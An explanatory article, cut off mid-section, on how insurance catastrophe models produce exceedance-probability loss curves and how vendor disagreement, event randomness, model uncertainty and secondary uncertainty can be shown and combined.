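# Combining competing catastrophe models and showing model uncertainty in insurance loss curves

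## How a catastrophe model produces a loss curve

A catastrophe model is a computer simulation that estimates the losses each disaster in a catalogue of possible disasters would cause to a given set of insured properties. Insurers and reinsurers (the companies that insure insurers) use these models to price cover for hurricanes, earthquakes, floods and wildfires, to decide how much reinsurance to buy, and to work out how much capital they need. The main output is the exceedance-probability (EP) curve, which gives the chance that an insurer will lose more than any given amount in a year. A handful of firms sell these models, and an insurer that runs two of them on the same properties can get two very different curves.

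### Why claims history is not enough

Car insurers see thousands of accidents a year and can use them to set next year's prices, but insurers can't do the same for disasters. In *Towards a More Dynamical Paradigm for Natural Catastrophe Risk Modeling*, Stephenson, Hunter and colleagues (2018) call historical claims an unreliable basis for loss estimates because the events are rare, the data are poor, the records are short, and technology and the economy keep changing what a given storm would cost. For example, NOAA's *Most Intense (3, 4, 5) Continental United States Hurricanes* (2024), which goes back to 1851, lists only four landfalls at Category 5, the top of the scale (1935, 1969, 1992 and 2018), too few to estimate the yearly risk to one county.

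Karen Clark, a pioneer of hurricane modelling, pointed out in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* (1992) that the previous twenty or so years had brought few hurricanes, particularly to Florida, while the coastal population grew rapidly. Churney and Ma (2012) put the rise in population density along the southeast Atlantic coast between 1970 and 1990 at 75%. An insurer that averaged its own claims over those decades got a low number, both because there had been few hurricanes and because the older claims came from a less populated coast.

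Hurricane Andrew struck south of Miami in August 1992 and cost insurers about $15.5 billion. Clark later told Business Insurance that people had thought the worst case was about $7 billion. At least 11 insurers became insolvent, according to Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026). After Andrew, catastrophe models went from a specialist tool to standard practice.

The main vendors have since changed names, and older papers use the old ones. Clark founded Applied Insurance Research in 1987; it became AIR Worldwide and is now Verisk. She later co-founded another firm, Karen Clark & Company. RMS (Risk Management Solutions) is now part of Moody's. EQECAT became part of CoreLogic, which now trades as Cotality.

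### From a storm to a claim

All these vendors build their models in much the same order, starting with the event catalogue. The catalogue describes each possible event by its physical characteristics, such as a hurricane's landfall point, peak wind speed and radius of maximum winds, or an earthquake's epicentre, depth and magnitude. Modellers usually fit statistical distributions to the historical record and draw new events from them, so most events in the catalogue have never happened. A catalogue often spans 10,000 simulated years. Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology* explains that these are 10,000 versions of a year under current conditions, not a reconstruction of the last 10,000 years.

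Each event in the catalogue needs a rate of occurrence. According to *Catastrophe Risk*, a guide for actuaries (Clark, Manghnani and Chang, 2025), modellers take the rate from scientific studies and expert opinion where there are few historical records, as for earthquakes. A catalogue can also miss a source of risk. The 1994 Northridge earthquake in California, for example, occurred on a fault that nobody had documented.

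The hazard module then calculates how intense each event would be at each location. For a windstorm, the measure of intensity may be the strongest three-second gust at every point on a grid. The model moves the storm forward in steps of perhaps fifteen minutes and allows for hills and rough ground. For an earthquake, the measure is ground shaking, adjusted for local soil. Few reliable measurements of hurricane winds over land exist, so modellers also use judgement here.

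Next, the vulnerability module turns intensity into damage. For each level of wind or shaking, a vulnerability curve gives the damage ratio, which is the repair cost as a share of the building's replacement value. A wooden house and a concrete office block need different curves, and a model contains thousands of them. Clark and colleagues report that most curves are based on expert judgement, even for Florida hurricanes, where insurers have given modellers claims data to tune them. Neighbouring houses in the same gust can suffer very different damage, so the model gives each ratio a spread, known as secondary uncertainty.

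The insurer supplies the exposure data, which include each property's location, its replacement value, and how and when it was built. The model multiplies replacement value by the damage ratio to get the loss before insurance terms, so mistakes in the data carry through to the loss. Gaps are harder to spot because the software fills them with estimates. The Lloyd's Market Association warned in *Catastrophe Modelling Guidance for Non-Catastrophe Modellers* (2013) that the software adds no extra uncertainty to the results when it does this.

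Finally, the financial module must apply the policy terms (deductibles, limits and reinsurance) to each event separately, because applying them to the average loss can give the wrong result. In an example from the Lloyd's Market Association, losses are $100 million one year in ten and zero in the other nine, an average of $10 million a year. A reinsurance contract covers up to $20 million of any loss above the first $20 million. It pays the full $20 million one year in ten, which costs the reinsurer an average of $2 million a year. Applying the contract to the average loss would give a payout of zero, because $10 million is below the $20 million threshold.

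### Event tables and year tables

The model now has a loss for every event, and vendors store the results in two formats. RMS traditionally supplied an event loss table, with one row per event giving its annual rate, its average loss and the spread around that average. *Rapidly bounding the exceedance probabilities of high aggregate losses* (2015) sets out the usual interpretation, which treats each row as an independent Poisson process. This means the event occurs at random, at a constant average rate, regardless of what has happened recently. Equivalently, disasters arrive in a single stream at the sum of all the rates, and the probability that a disaster is a particular event is proportional to that event's rate.

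AIR supplied a year loss table, which lists simulated years and the events and losses in each. *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results* (Homer and Li, 2017) gives a four-year example. Year 1 has one loss of 100, Year 2 has none, Year 3 has losses of 500 and 300, and Year 4 has one loss of 100. Sorting the annual losses in such a table produces the curve. With 10,000 simulated years, Verisk ranks the annual losses from largest to smallest, and the 40th has an exceedance probability of 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%.

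Insurers usually quote that 0.4% annual exceedance probability as a return period of 250 years, which is one divided by the probability. The loss at a chosen return period is called the probable maximum loss, or PML. The name comes from fire underwriting in the early 1900s. According to the documentation of the software package aggregate, it then meant the largest loss a building was likely to suffer from one fire if its protection systems worked. In catastrophe modelling, despite the name, there is by definition a known chance of losing more than the PML.

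Return periods are also easy to misread. A 100-year loss has a 1% chance of being exceeded every year, no matter how recently one occurred, and the figure applies only to the regions and perils in the analysis. The Lloyd's Market Association compares it to rolling a hundred-sided die. An insurer exposed to ten unrelated regions rolls ten dice a year and should expect a "1-in-100" loss in one of them about once a decade. A loss curve ranks events only by their cost, so it does not show a 100-year *event*. A rare Category 5 hurricane that skims the coast can cost less than a more common Category 3 that comes straight ashore.

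The average annual loss (AAL) is the expected loss per year. It can be calculated from a year loss table by dividing the sum of all losses by the number of years. With an event loss table, it is the sum of each event's rate times its average loss. Insurers often start from the AAL when they set a premium.

### The largest event and the year's total

A year can contain more than one disaster, so there are two EP curves. The occurrence exceedance probability (OEP) is the chance that the year's largest single event costs more than a given amount. The aggregate exceedance probability (AEP) is the chance that the year's events together cost more than that amount. In Homer and Li's small example table, the largest loss in Year 3 is 500, which is used for the OEP, and the total is 800, which is used for the AEP. The average annual loss (AAL) is the average of the annual totals, 250 in this table,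 and equals the area under the AEP curve.

The OEP and AEP curves are identical if no year has more than one loss, and they are close for earthquakes. For tornadoes and windstorms, the AEP curve can lie well above the OEP curve at every probability. Insurers need the OEP for much catastrophe reinsurance, which pays per event, and the AEP for stop-loss cover, which pays on the year's total.

An event loss table with a fixed loss for each event gives the OEP directly. Take any amount x. The events that cost more than x together form a Poisson process, whose rate is the sum of their rates. The chance that a Poisson process with rate Λ produces nothing in a year is exp(−Λ). The chance that it produces at least one such event is therefore

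OEP(x) = 1 − exp(−sum of the rates of events with loss above x).

The table below uses five hurricanes from *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), with their annual probabilities treated as rates.

| Hurricane | Annual rate | Loss | Running sum of rates | Chance per year of a loss this large or larger | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 5 | 0.003 | $15m | 0.003 | 0.30% | 334 years |
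| Category 4 | 0.006 | $8m | 0.009 | 0.90% | 112 years |
| Category 3 | 0.011 | $5m | 0.020 | 1.98% | 51 years |
| Category 2 | 0.030 | $3m | 0.050 | 4.88% | 21 years |
| Category 1 | 0.040 | $1m | 0.090 | 8.61% | 12 years |

The three hurricanes that cost more than $4 million have a combined rate of 0.003 + 0.006 + 0.011 = 0.020, so the chance of an event above that amount is 1 − exp(−0.020) = 0.0198, or 1.98%. With so few events, the curve falls in large steps. The chance of exceeding a loss just below $5 million is 1.98%, but the chance of exceeding $5 million is only 0.90%. The curve therefore crosses 1% at $5 million, which is the 100-year PML. A real catalogue has thousands of events and much smaller steps.

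The AAL is 0.003 × $15 million + 0.006 × $8 million and so on down the table, which comes to $278,000. The Category 2 storm contributes the most, $90,000, but the rarer storms determine the PML. The area under the OEP curve is slightly smaller, about $271,000, because that curve counts only the largest event in each year. This also affects the tail. No single event here can cost more than $15 million, but there is about a 0.03% chance that two or more storms in the same year together will.

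*Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* gets 8.73% in the last row instead of 8.61% because it treats the five figures as probabilities and multiplies together the chances that each storm does not occur. A Poisson rate of 0.040 allows for two such storms in one year, so it implies a slightly smaller chance of at least one than a probability of 0.040 does. The two methods give nearly the same result when rates are this low.

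The assumption that events arrive independently matters more. Four windstorms hit Europe in the winter of 2013/14 and cost insurers $1.38 billion (Christian), $0.96 billion (Xavier), $0.47 billion (Dirk) and $0.36 billion (Tini). Christian accounted for less than half of the total, so a model that ignores such clustering can estimate losses from single storms correctly and still understate the chance of a very bad year. Stephenson and colleagues trace much of this kind of clustering to large-scale climate patterns that raise the rate of storms for a whole season. When they added clustering to an artificial event loss table in several ways, the tail of the aggregate curve proved highly sensitive to the method.

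### A current curve, and why another vendor's would differ

Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) puts the AAL for insured property worldwide at $171 billion. On the report's aggregate curve, the 20-year loss is $309 billion, the 100-year loss is $477 billion and the 250-year loss is $606 billion.

An insurer can add AALs across regions, but not 100-year losses. In the same report, the AALs of the five regions sum to the global AAL, apart from rounding. Their 100-year losses sum to $694 billion, far more than the global 100-year loss of $477 billion, because a very bad year in North America is rarely also a very bad year in Europe and Asia. To combine regions or perils correctly, an insurer has to add the losses within each simulated year, then rank the years by total loss.

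In 2021 Verisk put the global AAL at $87 billion and the 100-year loss at $285 billion. Some of the increase since then is real, because there is more property in dangerous places and rebuilding costs more. Verisk also attributes part of it to newly modelled regions and perils, better data and revisions of its own view of the risk.

One firm's curve can move that much in five years, so it is not surprising that rival firms' curves disagree in any one year. The vendors mostly start from the same public data, and Clark and colleagues attribute the differences to how each vendor interprets that data. For example, the hurricane record goes back to about 1850, and vendors have to judge which parts of it describe the next few years. In 2013, according to the Lloyd's Market Association, AIR's near-term view used only past years in which the Atlantic had been in a warm phase, as it was then. RMS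 instead combined several academic forecasting models, weighted by how well each matched the previous five years. Both approaches are defensible, but they put different rates in the table. The hazard and vulnerability modules involve similar choices, about how fast winds weaken over land or how well a roof of a certain age holds.

Claims data can correct some of these choices, but mainly for smaller, more frequent losses. In most countries, no disaster has struck the areas with the most insured property in recent decades, so there is little data for checking the largest losses on the curve. Estimates differ even for Hurricane Andrew, which every vendor has studied. Insurance Journal reports that RMS and Verisk put the insured cost of a repeat at roughly $100 billion, while Karen Clark & Company puts it at $70 billion.

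## Event randomness and uncertainty about the model

The $30 billion gap between the vendors' estimates for a repeat of Hurricane Andrew comes from disagreement about how much damage that storm would do today. Because all the estimates start from the same storm, the gap doesn't come from chance in which hurricanes make landfall, and simulating more years won't resolve the disagreement.

Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in which events happen, taking the model as correct. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model, parameters or data are correct. Miller explains the difference with a pair of dice in *Uncertainty in Hurricane Risk Modeling and Implications for Securitization* (1999). Nobody can predict the next roll, even of fair dice, and a simulation handles that kind of randomness well. A simulation that assumes the dice are fair can't test that assumption, however long it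 runs, but a record of real rolls would help.

### One curve for each candidate model

*Quantifying uncertainty in Probability of Exceedence (PE) curves*, Rougier's slides for a workshop at Lloyd's of London, uses the example of floodwater depth at a bridge in a town centre. Rougier defines a climate as a list of possible storms with a probability for each. A flood model turns each storm into a maximum depth at the bridge. Adding up the probabilities of all the storms that produce more than a given depth gives one point on the curve. The curve follows from the list, so it summarises only aleatory uncertainty.

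If scientists can't agree on the climate, there are several lists and several curves. Rougier draws five and gives them probabilities of 30%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 10%. A sixth curve combines them, and beside it Rougier writes "This step is quite contentious!" It is easy to see why. The 30% is a degree of belief, since nobody can count how often that climate turns out to be the right one. And someone who sees only the combined curve can't tell whether the five candidates nearly coincided or lay far apart. (The ways of merging curves have a section of their own below.)

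Rougier's sources of epistemic uncertainty include climate and the physics that turns a storm into a pattern of flooding. Rougier asks whether the physics might be the largest source.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) ranks ways of describing risk on a scale from 0 to 5. It puts a single curve at level 4, with the objection that such a curve mixes randomness with gaps in knowledge, so nobody can separate the two. Level 5 is a family of curves, and the distance between them shows how much the data sources or experts differ.

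Both descriptions of a single curve can be right, because what a curve includes depends on how the modeller built it. A curve built from one best-estimate rate per event reflects only randomness, while one that averages over several possible rates also includes some epistemic uncertainty. The two curves look alike. Miller noted in 1999 that a vendor's curve may or may not reflect uncertainty about parameters, depending on the modeller's "art".

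Vendors' regulatory filings give some idea of which uncertainties a loss curve includes. Florida has a commission that vets hurricane models before insurers can use them to justify their rates. In the curve that Moody's RMS (2023) described to the commission, the number of hurricanes in a year follows a Poisson distribution, and each hurricane's loss follows a beta distribution, which represents secondary uncertainty. The calculation leaves out uncertainty about the event rates and the vulnerability curves. The software offers alternative sets of rates, and "high" and "low" vulnerability curves for sensitivity tests. Users can run these separately but can't use them in a Florida residential rate filing. The 2023 filing covers version 23 of the model, and The Royal Gazette reported that the commission has since approved version 25.

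### The same 1% chance, known and unknown

Suppose an insurer covers a building against flood and knows that the chance of a flood is exactly 1% every year. For a building in another town, two models disagree. One gives an annual chance of 0.1% and the other 1.9%, and the insurer thinks each is equally likely to be right. The average is 1%, so both buildings have the same chance of a claim next year, and the expected loss on a one-year policy for either building alone is also the same.

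| | Known 1% chance | Even bet between 0.1% and 1.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flood next year | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of flood years in 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one in 50 years | 39.5% | 33.3% |
| Chance of two or more in 50 years | 8.9% | 12.3% |
| Annual chance after a flood in the first year | 1% | 1.81% |
| Annual chance after 50 years without a flood | 1% | 0.62% |

Over 50 years, the two buildings have different chances of flooding. With a known 1% annual chance, the probability of at least one flood is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. For the other building, it is 4.9% if the low estimate is right and 61.7% if the high one is, for an average of 33.3%. Both buildings have the same expected number of flood years, 0.5 in 50, but in the uncertain case most of the expected floods come from the possibility that the high estimate is right. The insurer is therefore more likely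 to see no flood at the uncertain building, and also more likely to see several.

A flood at the second building should also change the insurer's estimate. A flood is 19 times as likely under the 1.9% estimate as under the 0.1% estimate, so one flood moves the odds between them from 1:1 to 19:1. The insurer should now give the high estimate a 95% probability, which makes the new annual chance of a flood 0.95 × 1.9% + 0.05 × 0.1% = 1.81%. The insurer has good reason to raise its price by about 80%, even though the river has not changed. A flood at the first building would be bad luck and no reason to change the price.

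Quiet years carry much less information. One year without a flood lowers the uncertain estimate from 1% to 0.99%, and 50 such years lower it to 0.62%. An insurer that updates correctly will raise its estimates sharply after a disaster and lower them slowly between disasters.

### Why pooling does not remove a shared error

Insurance works because independent losses average out. Suppose an insurer sells 100,000 one-year flood contracts, each covering a different place, and floods occur independently. If each place is known to have a 1% annual chance of flooding, the insurer expects 1,000 claims, with a standard deviation of about 31. That is about 3% of the expected number, and the percentage would fall if the insurer sold more contracts.

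Now suppose one model supplies the rate for every contract, and the true rate for all of them is either 0.1% or 1.9%. The insurer will get about 100 claims or about 1,900. The average is still 1,000, but the standard deviation is about 900, or 90% of the average. Selling ten times as many contracts would leave that percentage almost unchanged.

This effect comes from a correlation of only 0.8% between any two contracts. The uncertain rate has a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points, so its variance is 0.009² = 0.000081. A single contract either has a claim or doesn't, so its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The correlation is the first variance divided by the second. An insurer could easily miss a correlation this small in its claims data, but across 100,000 contracts it accounts for almost all of the risk.

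Wong, Chen and Dong, in *Uncertainty Modeling for Disaster Loss Estimation*, describe the same effect in an earthquake model. Seismologists have several competing equations for how shaking fades with distance from a fault. Two neighbouring sites can still shake differently for reasons the equation leaves out, and these differences average out over many sites. But if the chosen equation overestimates shaking, it does so at every site. Likewise, if the true average damage ratio for a type of building is 10% and the modeller uses 8%, the model will tend to underestimate the loss on every building of that type.

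Their numerical example has 100 locations insured for $100,000 each, with an expected loss of 10%, so the portfolio's expected loss is $1 million. The standard deviation at each location is 1.6 times the mean. The portfolio's standard deviation is about 0.16 times its mean if losses are fully independent, and about ten times larger if they are fully correlated. The difference matters particularly to reinsurers, because only the correlated losses reach a second, higher reinsurance contract.

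Real portfolios lie in between, because some errors are local. A mistake about one fault's rate has no effect on losses from another fault. Wong and colleagues found that uncertainty in event rates gave the average annual loss a 90% interval of ±26% for portfolios spread over a large area and ±45% for concentrated ones. Spreading a portfolio out reduces the effect of local errors, but it does little to reduce the effect of an error in a vulnerability curve that the vendor applies to every wooden house on the coast.

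### Is the distinction a sharp one?

The distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model and on what is known at the time. Grossi (2004), in *Sources, Nature, and Impact of Uncertainties on Catastrophe Modeling*, quotes the seismologists Hanks and Cornell, who wrote that what is aleatory in one model can be partly epistemic in another, and that what looks like randomness today may later turn out to be ignorance. For example, a modeller without a soil map has to treat some of the variation in shaking between sites as chance, but could calculate part of it with a map. Writers also differ on what counts as aleatory. The book chapter *Model and data limitations* (2013) includes randomness in the hazard itself, and "possibly" randomness in the responses to it.

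Taylor, Murnane and colleagues (2013), in *Epistemic Uncertainty, Rival Models, and Closure*, go further and criticize the practice of dividing uncertainty sharply into the two types and then using the division to calculate a total. They conclude that two versions of this practice, one for a single model and one for a weighted combination of rival models, both lead to serious contradictions and biases.

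Their alternative, robust simulation, starts with a single preferred model. The analyst then looks for the credible rival models that differ most from it, runs those as well, and tests how stable the resulting loss distributions are. This produces a preferred result and a set of credible alternatives, whereas a weighted combination would produce a single result. The analyst still has to decide which rivals are credible, and stricter criteria will narrow the range of results.

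The usual defence of the standard practice is that probability can describe both kinds of uncertainty. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) notes that some authors would use probabilities only for aleatory uncertainty, but it sides with the majority, who use them for both kinds. It argues that Bayesians can treat probability as a degree of belief and that anyone else can use it because it is practical. This answers people who object to attaching a 30% probability to a climate, but not Taylor and colleagues, who object that the calculations built on the distinction go wrong.

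It is better to claim less for the distinction between event randomness and model uncertainty. Grossi reports that developers of catastrophe models do not necessarily separate the two, and concentrate on leaving nothing out, counting nothing twice and documenting what they did. An insurer can ask two questions about any source of uncertainty: would a mistake here affect many policies at once, and would a new disaster change the estimate? The results in the flood example depend only on the answers, so they hold even if the line between randomness and ignorance is blurred. Robust simulation relies on something similar, since searching for credible rival models amounts to searching for epistemic uncertainty.

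### The error from simulating too few years

Simulation error is the easiest uncertainty to show as a band around a loss curve. Florida International University's *The Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model* (2025) describes a model that simulates 60,000 years, so its 100-year loss is about the 600th largest. If the model were rerun with new random numbers, the number of years above that amount would vary with a standard deviation of roughly the square root of 600, or 24. A 95% interval therefore runs from about 552 to 648 years, which is ±8% on the exceedance probability. With 10,000 simulated years, it would be about ±20%.

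Rougier uses the more general Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which gives a confidence band for the whole curve at once. At 95% confidence, the band extends √(ln 40 / (2N)) above and below the estimated curve, where N is the number of simulations. That is 14 percentage points for 100 simulations and 4 for 1,000. Even with 10,000 simulations it is 1.4 points, which is more than the 1% probability that defines the 100-year loss. The method suits the middle of the curve, but insurers care about the tail and need an interval for the specific return period.

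In either case, a vendor can halve the error by simulating four times as many years. The historical record is a harder problem.

### Miller's bootstrap

Miller, who worked at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, set out to measure how much a loss curve might change if a different set of hurricanes had occurred. About 210 hurricanes had struck the eastern United States in the previous 100 years. Every hurricane model relies on some version of that record, which is only one sample of what the climate could have produced.

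The statistical method for such cases is the bootstrap. The analyst draws 210 hurricanes at random from the actual 210, allowing repeats, treats the result as an alternative history, and builds the model again from it. Repeating this 500 times shows how much the answer depends on the luck of the record. But building 500 hurricane models is out of the question, so Miller took a short cut:

1. Run a commercial model on a portfolio to get the distribution of losses from a single random hurricane, and fit a smooth mathematical curve to it.
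2. Draw 210 losses from the fitted curve and fit a new curve to those. Do this 500 times.
3. Estimate separately how uncertain the average number of hurricanes per year is. From 96 years of data, Miller put it at 2.07, with a standard error of 0.16.
4. Combine 19 percentiles of the hurricane rate with 19 percentiles of the loss distribution. This gives 361 values of the exceedance probability at each loss, and sorting them gives the 5th and 95th percentiles.

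Miller applied this to a personal, a commercial and a specialty portfolio. Between return periods of about 80 and 1,000 years, the 90% band ran from roughly 0.5 to 2.5 times the original loss in all three. An insurer with a modelled 100-year loss of $1 billion could therefore have a true figure anywhere from about $500 million to $2.5 billion. Almost all of the width came from uncertainty about the losses per hurricane. The hurricane rate added very little because a century of data is enough to estimate it fairly well.

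A rough check shows that a band of this size is plausible. Only storms that pass within a window of about 200 nautical miles can damage a given site, and on average about 14 of the 210 storms would have passed within it. The standard deviation of a random count averaging 14 is about 3.7, or 27%. Miller rounds this to 30%, which gives a 90% interval of ±50% for the loss at that site, before including other sources of uncertainty.

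Miller calls the result a lower bound because it includes only the uncertainty from having a short record. The method assumes the commercial model's engineering is correct, so all 500 alternative histories share any error in the vulnerability curves.

Investors at the time saw a much narrower margin of error. In a catastrophe bond, investors lose their money if a specified disaster loss occurs. For a bond that covered the insurer USAA, a rating agency reported an expected loss of 0.72% a year, with a 99% confidence level 0.18 percentage points higher. That margin, a quarter of the expected loss, covered only simulation error. Miller calculated the equivalent margin for the shortness of the hurricane record on the three test portfolios and got 1.9 to 2.3 times the expected loss, which is almost ten times as large. Halving this margin would take another 300 years of hurricane records.

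### Logic trees, means and fractiles

A bootstrap works with one model. Earthquake analysts often have several competing theories and little data to choose among them, so they use a logic tree. The analyst lists the alternatives at each step of the model and gives each a weight. Grossi's example has two possible slip rates for a fault, two soil types, two equations for how shaking fades with distance and two damage functions, which makes 16 branches. In a full analysis, each branch produces its own EP curve. The weight of a branch is the product of the weights along it, which often come from expert opinion.

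The analyst can summarize the weighted set of curves with a mean curve, which is the weighted average of the probabilities at each loss, or with several fractile (percentile) curves, such as the 5th, 50th and 95th. Seismic hazard analysts disagree about which should guide decisions, and the disagreement matters most in the tail.

Suppose nine equally weighted branches put the annual chance of some very large loss at 0.01%, and a tenth puts it at 1%. The median is 0.01%, but the mean is 0.109%, almost eleven times as high. People who distrust the mean point out that nearly all of it comes from one extreme branch, whose weight may be little more than a guess. Its defenders reply that anyone pricing a one-year contract needs the mean, for the same reason that the even bet between 0.1% and 1.9% has the same one-year price as a known 1%. They can add that a fractile doesn't show how bad the worst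 branches are, since the median would still be 0.01% if the tenth branch put the chance at 10%.

An analyst can report both the mean and the fractiles. The mean gives the expected loss, and the fractiles show how much the branches differ. A fractile curve needs careful interpretation because it does not usually represent any one model. The branch at the 95th percentile for moderate losses may not be the one at the 95th percentile for extreme losses.

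Grossi reports both event randomness and model uncertainty for Charleston, South Carolina, which had a magnitude 7.3 earthquake in 1886 and no other large one on record. RMS, EQECAT and AIR each ran their own model on the same 170,000 buildings and supplied a mean loss curve with 5th and 95th percentile curves. Their mean estimates of the chance of losing more than $1 billion in a year were 0.91%, 0.51% and 0.53%, which average 0.65%. The combined band for that chance ran from 0.27% to 1.17%.

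| Charleston earthquake loss | Mean | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of losing more than $1 billion | 0.65% | 0.27% | 1.17% |
| Annual chance of losing more than $15 billion | 0.064% | 0.02% | 0.22% |
| 500-year loss | $4.6 billion | $1.5 billion | $17.1 billion |

The band widens in relative terms as losses grow. The upper bound is about four times the lower bound at $1 billion and eleven times at $15 billion. One vendor stopped its curve at the 1,000-year point because it considered the modelling too uncertain beyond that.

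The researchers built the combined band from the most extreme of the three vendors' limits at each point, to avoid favouring any vendor. Grossi calls the result a 90% interval, but even if each vendor meant its own band to contain the truth 90% of the time, we don't know how often the combined band would. It is safer to read it as the full range of what three competent firms thought plausible in 1999.

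### How wide is a typical band?

Guy Carpenter estimated in 2011 that the true PML for a portfolio spread across a whole country could plausibly lie between 60% and 190% of the modelled figure, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Insurers should use multi-model approach to reduce catastrophe model uncertainty* (2011). For a local portfolio, the range was 25% to 430%.

The national band is close to Miller's, despite the different method. The local bands are wider, which is reasonable because few storms have struck any one stretch of coast and no other regions offset a local error. Guy Carpenter gave the example of a model that produces a 100-year loss of $1,117,243,572. The insurer should take this to mean about $1 billion, or possibly $600 million or $2 billion.

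These bands largely leave out uncertainty about the insurer's description of its own buildings, which can have a large effect on the modelled losses. The reinsurer TransRe's *Catastrophe Model Implementation Uncertainty* (2015) tested this effect with one typhoon model and one database of property in China. It applied, in turn, the assumptions that ten large Chinese insurers had each made about how their buildings were constructed and how many storeys they had. Together, these insurers had more than 80% of the market. The highest losses were more than double the lowest along the entire curve.

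All ten insurers had large national portfolios, and TransRe thought it unlikely that their buildings differed that much. Depending on the assumptions, the modelled rate on line (the premium as a share of the maximum payout) for one layer of reinsurance ranged from 5% to 14%. TransRe calls this implementation uncertainty and says it can be at least as large as aleatory or epistemic uncertainty. By the definitions used here it is epistemic, because an insurer could find out how many storeys its buildings have.

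Better data can change a loss curve substantially. The US government's earthquake model, HAZUS, assumed by default that all of the Charleston area stood on stiff soil, which gave a 500-year loss of $8.4 billion. When researchers put in a map of the actual soils, which included rock and soft ground, the loss fell to $6.65 billion. The default overstated the loss in this case, but in the TransRe test an insurer could have halved its modelled loss by choosing convenient assumptions.

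### Four intervals for one Florida loss

By 2009, four vendors had filed estimates with the Florida commission of the 100-year hurricane loss for the same property, each with a 95% uncertainty interval. The property was all the personal residential exposure of the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund in 2007, without deductibles. *Property Catastrophe Model Blending* (2014), a set of slides from a Casualty Actuarial Society seminar, shows the results side by side.

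| Vendor | 100-year loss | 95% interval | Interval relative to the vendor's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR | $50.6bn | $48.4bn to $52.7bn | 0.96 to 1.04 |
| RMS | $47.5bn | $25.8bn to $74.5bn | 0.54 to 1.57 |
| EQECAT | $56.3bn | $17.9bn to $103.2bn | 0.32 to 1.83 |
| ARA (Applied Research Associates) | $62.1bn | $43.0bn to $145.7bn | 0.69 to 2.35 |

The central estimates are fairly close, with the highest 31% above the lowest, but the intervals differ much more in width. RMS's interval is more than eleven times as wide as AIR's, and EQECAT's is twenty times as wide as AIR's. AIR's interval excludes the central estimates of the other three vendors, while each of the other intervals contains all four estimates.

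The vendors all worked from much the same record of Florida hurricanes, so AIR did not have ten times as much information as its competitors. The vendors' intervals more likely included different kinds of uncertainty. The CAS slides don't list what went into each interval, but the widths offer some clues.

AIR's ±4% is about what simulation error alone would produce. On another hurricane curve in the same slides, the loss rises by 38% between the 50-year and 100-year points and by 33% between the 100-year and 200-year points. On a curve that steep, the ±8% error in probability from a 60,000-year simulation produces an error of about ±3.5% in the loss. If Miller is even roughly right about the effect of a short record, AIR's interval can't have included that effect. The other three vendors' intervals are of the same order as Miller's band and Guy Carpenter's, so they probably included some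 uncertainty about the hazard, the damage or both. This is only an inference from the widths, which can't show which uncertainties each vendor included.

AIR's interval is the narrowest, but that is not evidence that its model is the best. The central estimates also call for some caution. In June 2011, Insurance Journal (2011) reported a 100-year loss of $52 billion from RMS's revised model, based on the Catastrophe Fund's numbers, compared with $47.5 billion in the slides. The $4.5 billion gap is slightly larger than the whole width of AIR's interval, and a different year of exposure data or a different setting might explain it.

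Vendors' estimates can also differ by far more than the width of any of these bands. Dusseau et al. (2026) compared seven flood models and found that Karen Clark & Company's estimate of flood damage in Florida was about one-thirteenth of the others. Across the United States, First Street's estimates were roughly twice as high as the rest. The three models that the federal flood insurance programme uses for pricing came within 4% of its historical claims. Claims data therefore provide some basis for choosing among models, at least for smaller and more frequent losses.

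It would help to list what every interval leaves out. *Climate-Conditioned Cascade Modeling for Multi-Peril Reinsurance* (2026), a recent example of this practice, reports a 90% range for simulation variation separately from a range that adds uncertainty about the model's parameters, based on 100 alternative parameter sets. It also states that the wider range still omits part of the uncertainty about how severe the losses are.

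Florida's current rules partly address model uncertainty. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025) requires vendors to complete a table called Form A-8. For annual exceedance probabilities from 20% down to 0.1%, they must give the expected loss with 10% and 90% loss levels, both for the largest hurricane of the year and for the year's total. This is an 80% range, so it will look narrower than the 95% intervals from 2009 even if nothing else has changed. Vendors must also describe how uncertainty in their vulnerability functions affects the two levels. The form has no matching instruction for uncertainty about hurricane rates, so two vendors can complete the same columns correctly even if their ranges include different sources of uncertainty.

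## How much one event will cost: secondary uncertainty

In the earlier five-hurricane example, each storm had a single loss, so the Category 3 storm always cost $5 million. Nobody can predict a storm's cost that precisely, even knowing its track and wind speeds, so catastrophe models usually give each event a range of possible losses. *Accounting for Secondary Uncertainty* (Varghese and Rau-Chaplin, 2013) defines primary uncertainty as uncertainty about whether an event occurs in a simulated year, and secondary uncertainty as uncertainty about the size of the loss if it does.

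### Where the spread comes from

In the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan, one apartment building toppled while an identical one nearby stayed standing. Guin's *Understanding Uncertainty* uses this example to show why Verisk's models assign each level of shaking or wind a range of possible damage, from none to total.

The shaking at each building is uncertain too. Wong and colleagues give an equation for ground shaking with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.28 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Since 10^0.28 is about 1.9, roughly one site in six will shake more than 1.9 times as hard as the equation's median, and one in six will shake about half as hard as the median or less.

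The insurer may also not know exactly what or where the building is. An inexact location matters most for floods, where a few tens of metres can separate a dry building from a flooded one. If the insurer has only a postcode, a model can use the flood depth at the postcode's centre, or it can sample depths from every grid cell in the postcode, as the flood-modelling firm Fathom's model does (*Cat model uncertainty*, 2026). Only sampling includes the uncertainty about the address in the spread of losses. Two models that both include secondary uncertainty can therefore cover different sources of it.

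### From three numbers to a distribution

An RMS-style event loss table lists each event's annual rate and summarizes the spread of its possible losses with a mean, a standard deviation (in two parts, explained below) and an exposure, which is the most the insurer could lose. Modelers usually fit a beta distribution to these loss figures. The distribution covers values between 0 and 1, and two parameters, α and β, set its shape. Multiplying the values by the exposure turns them into losses.

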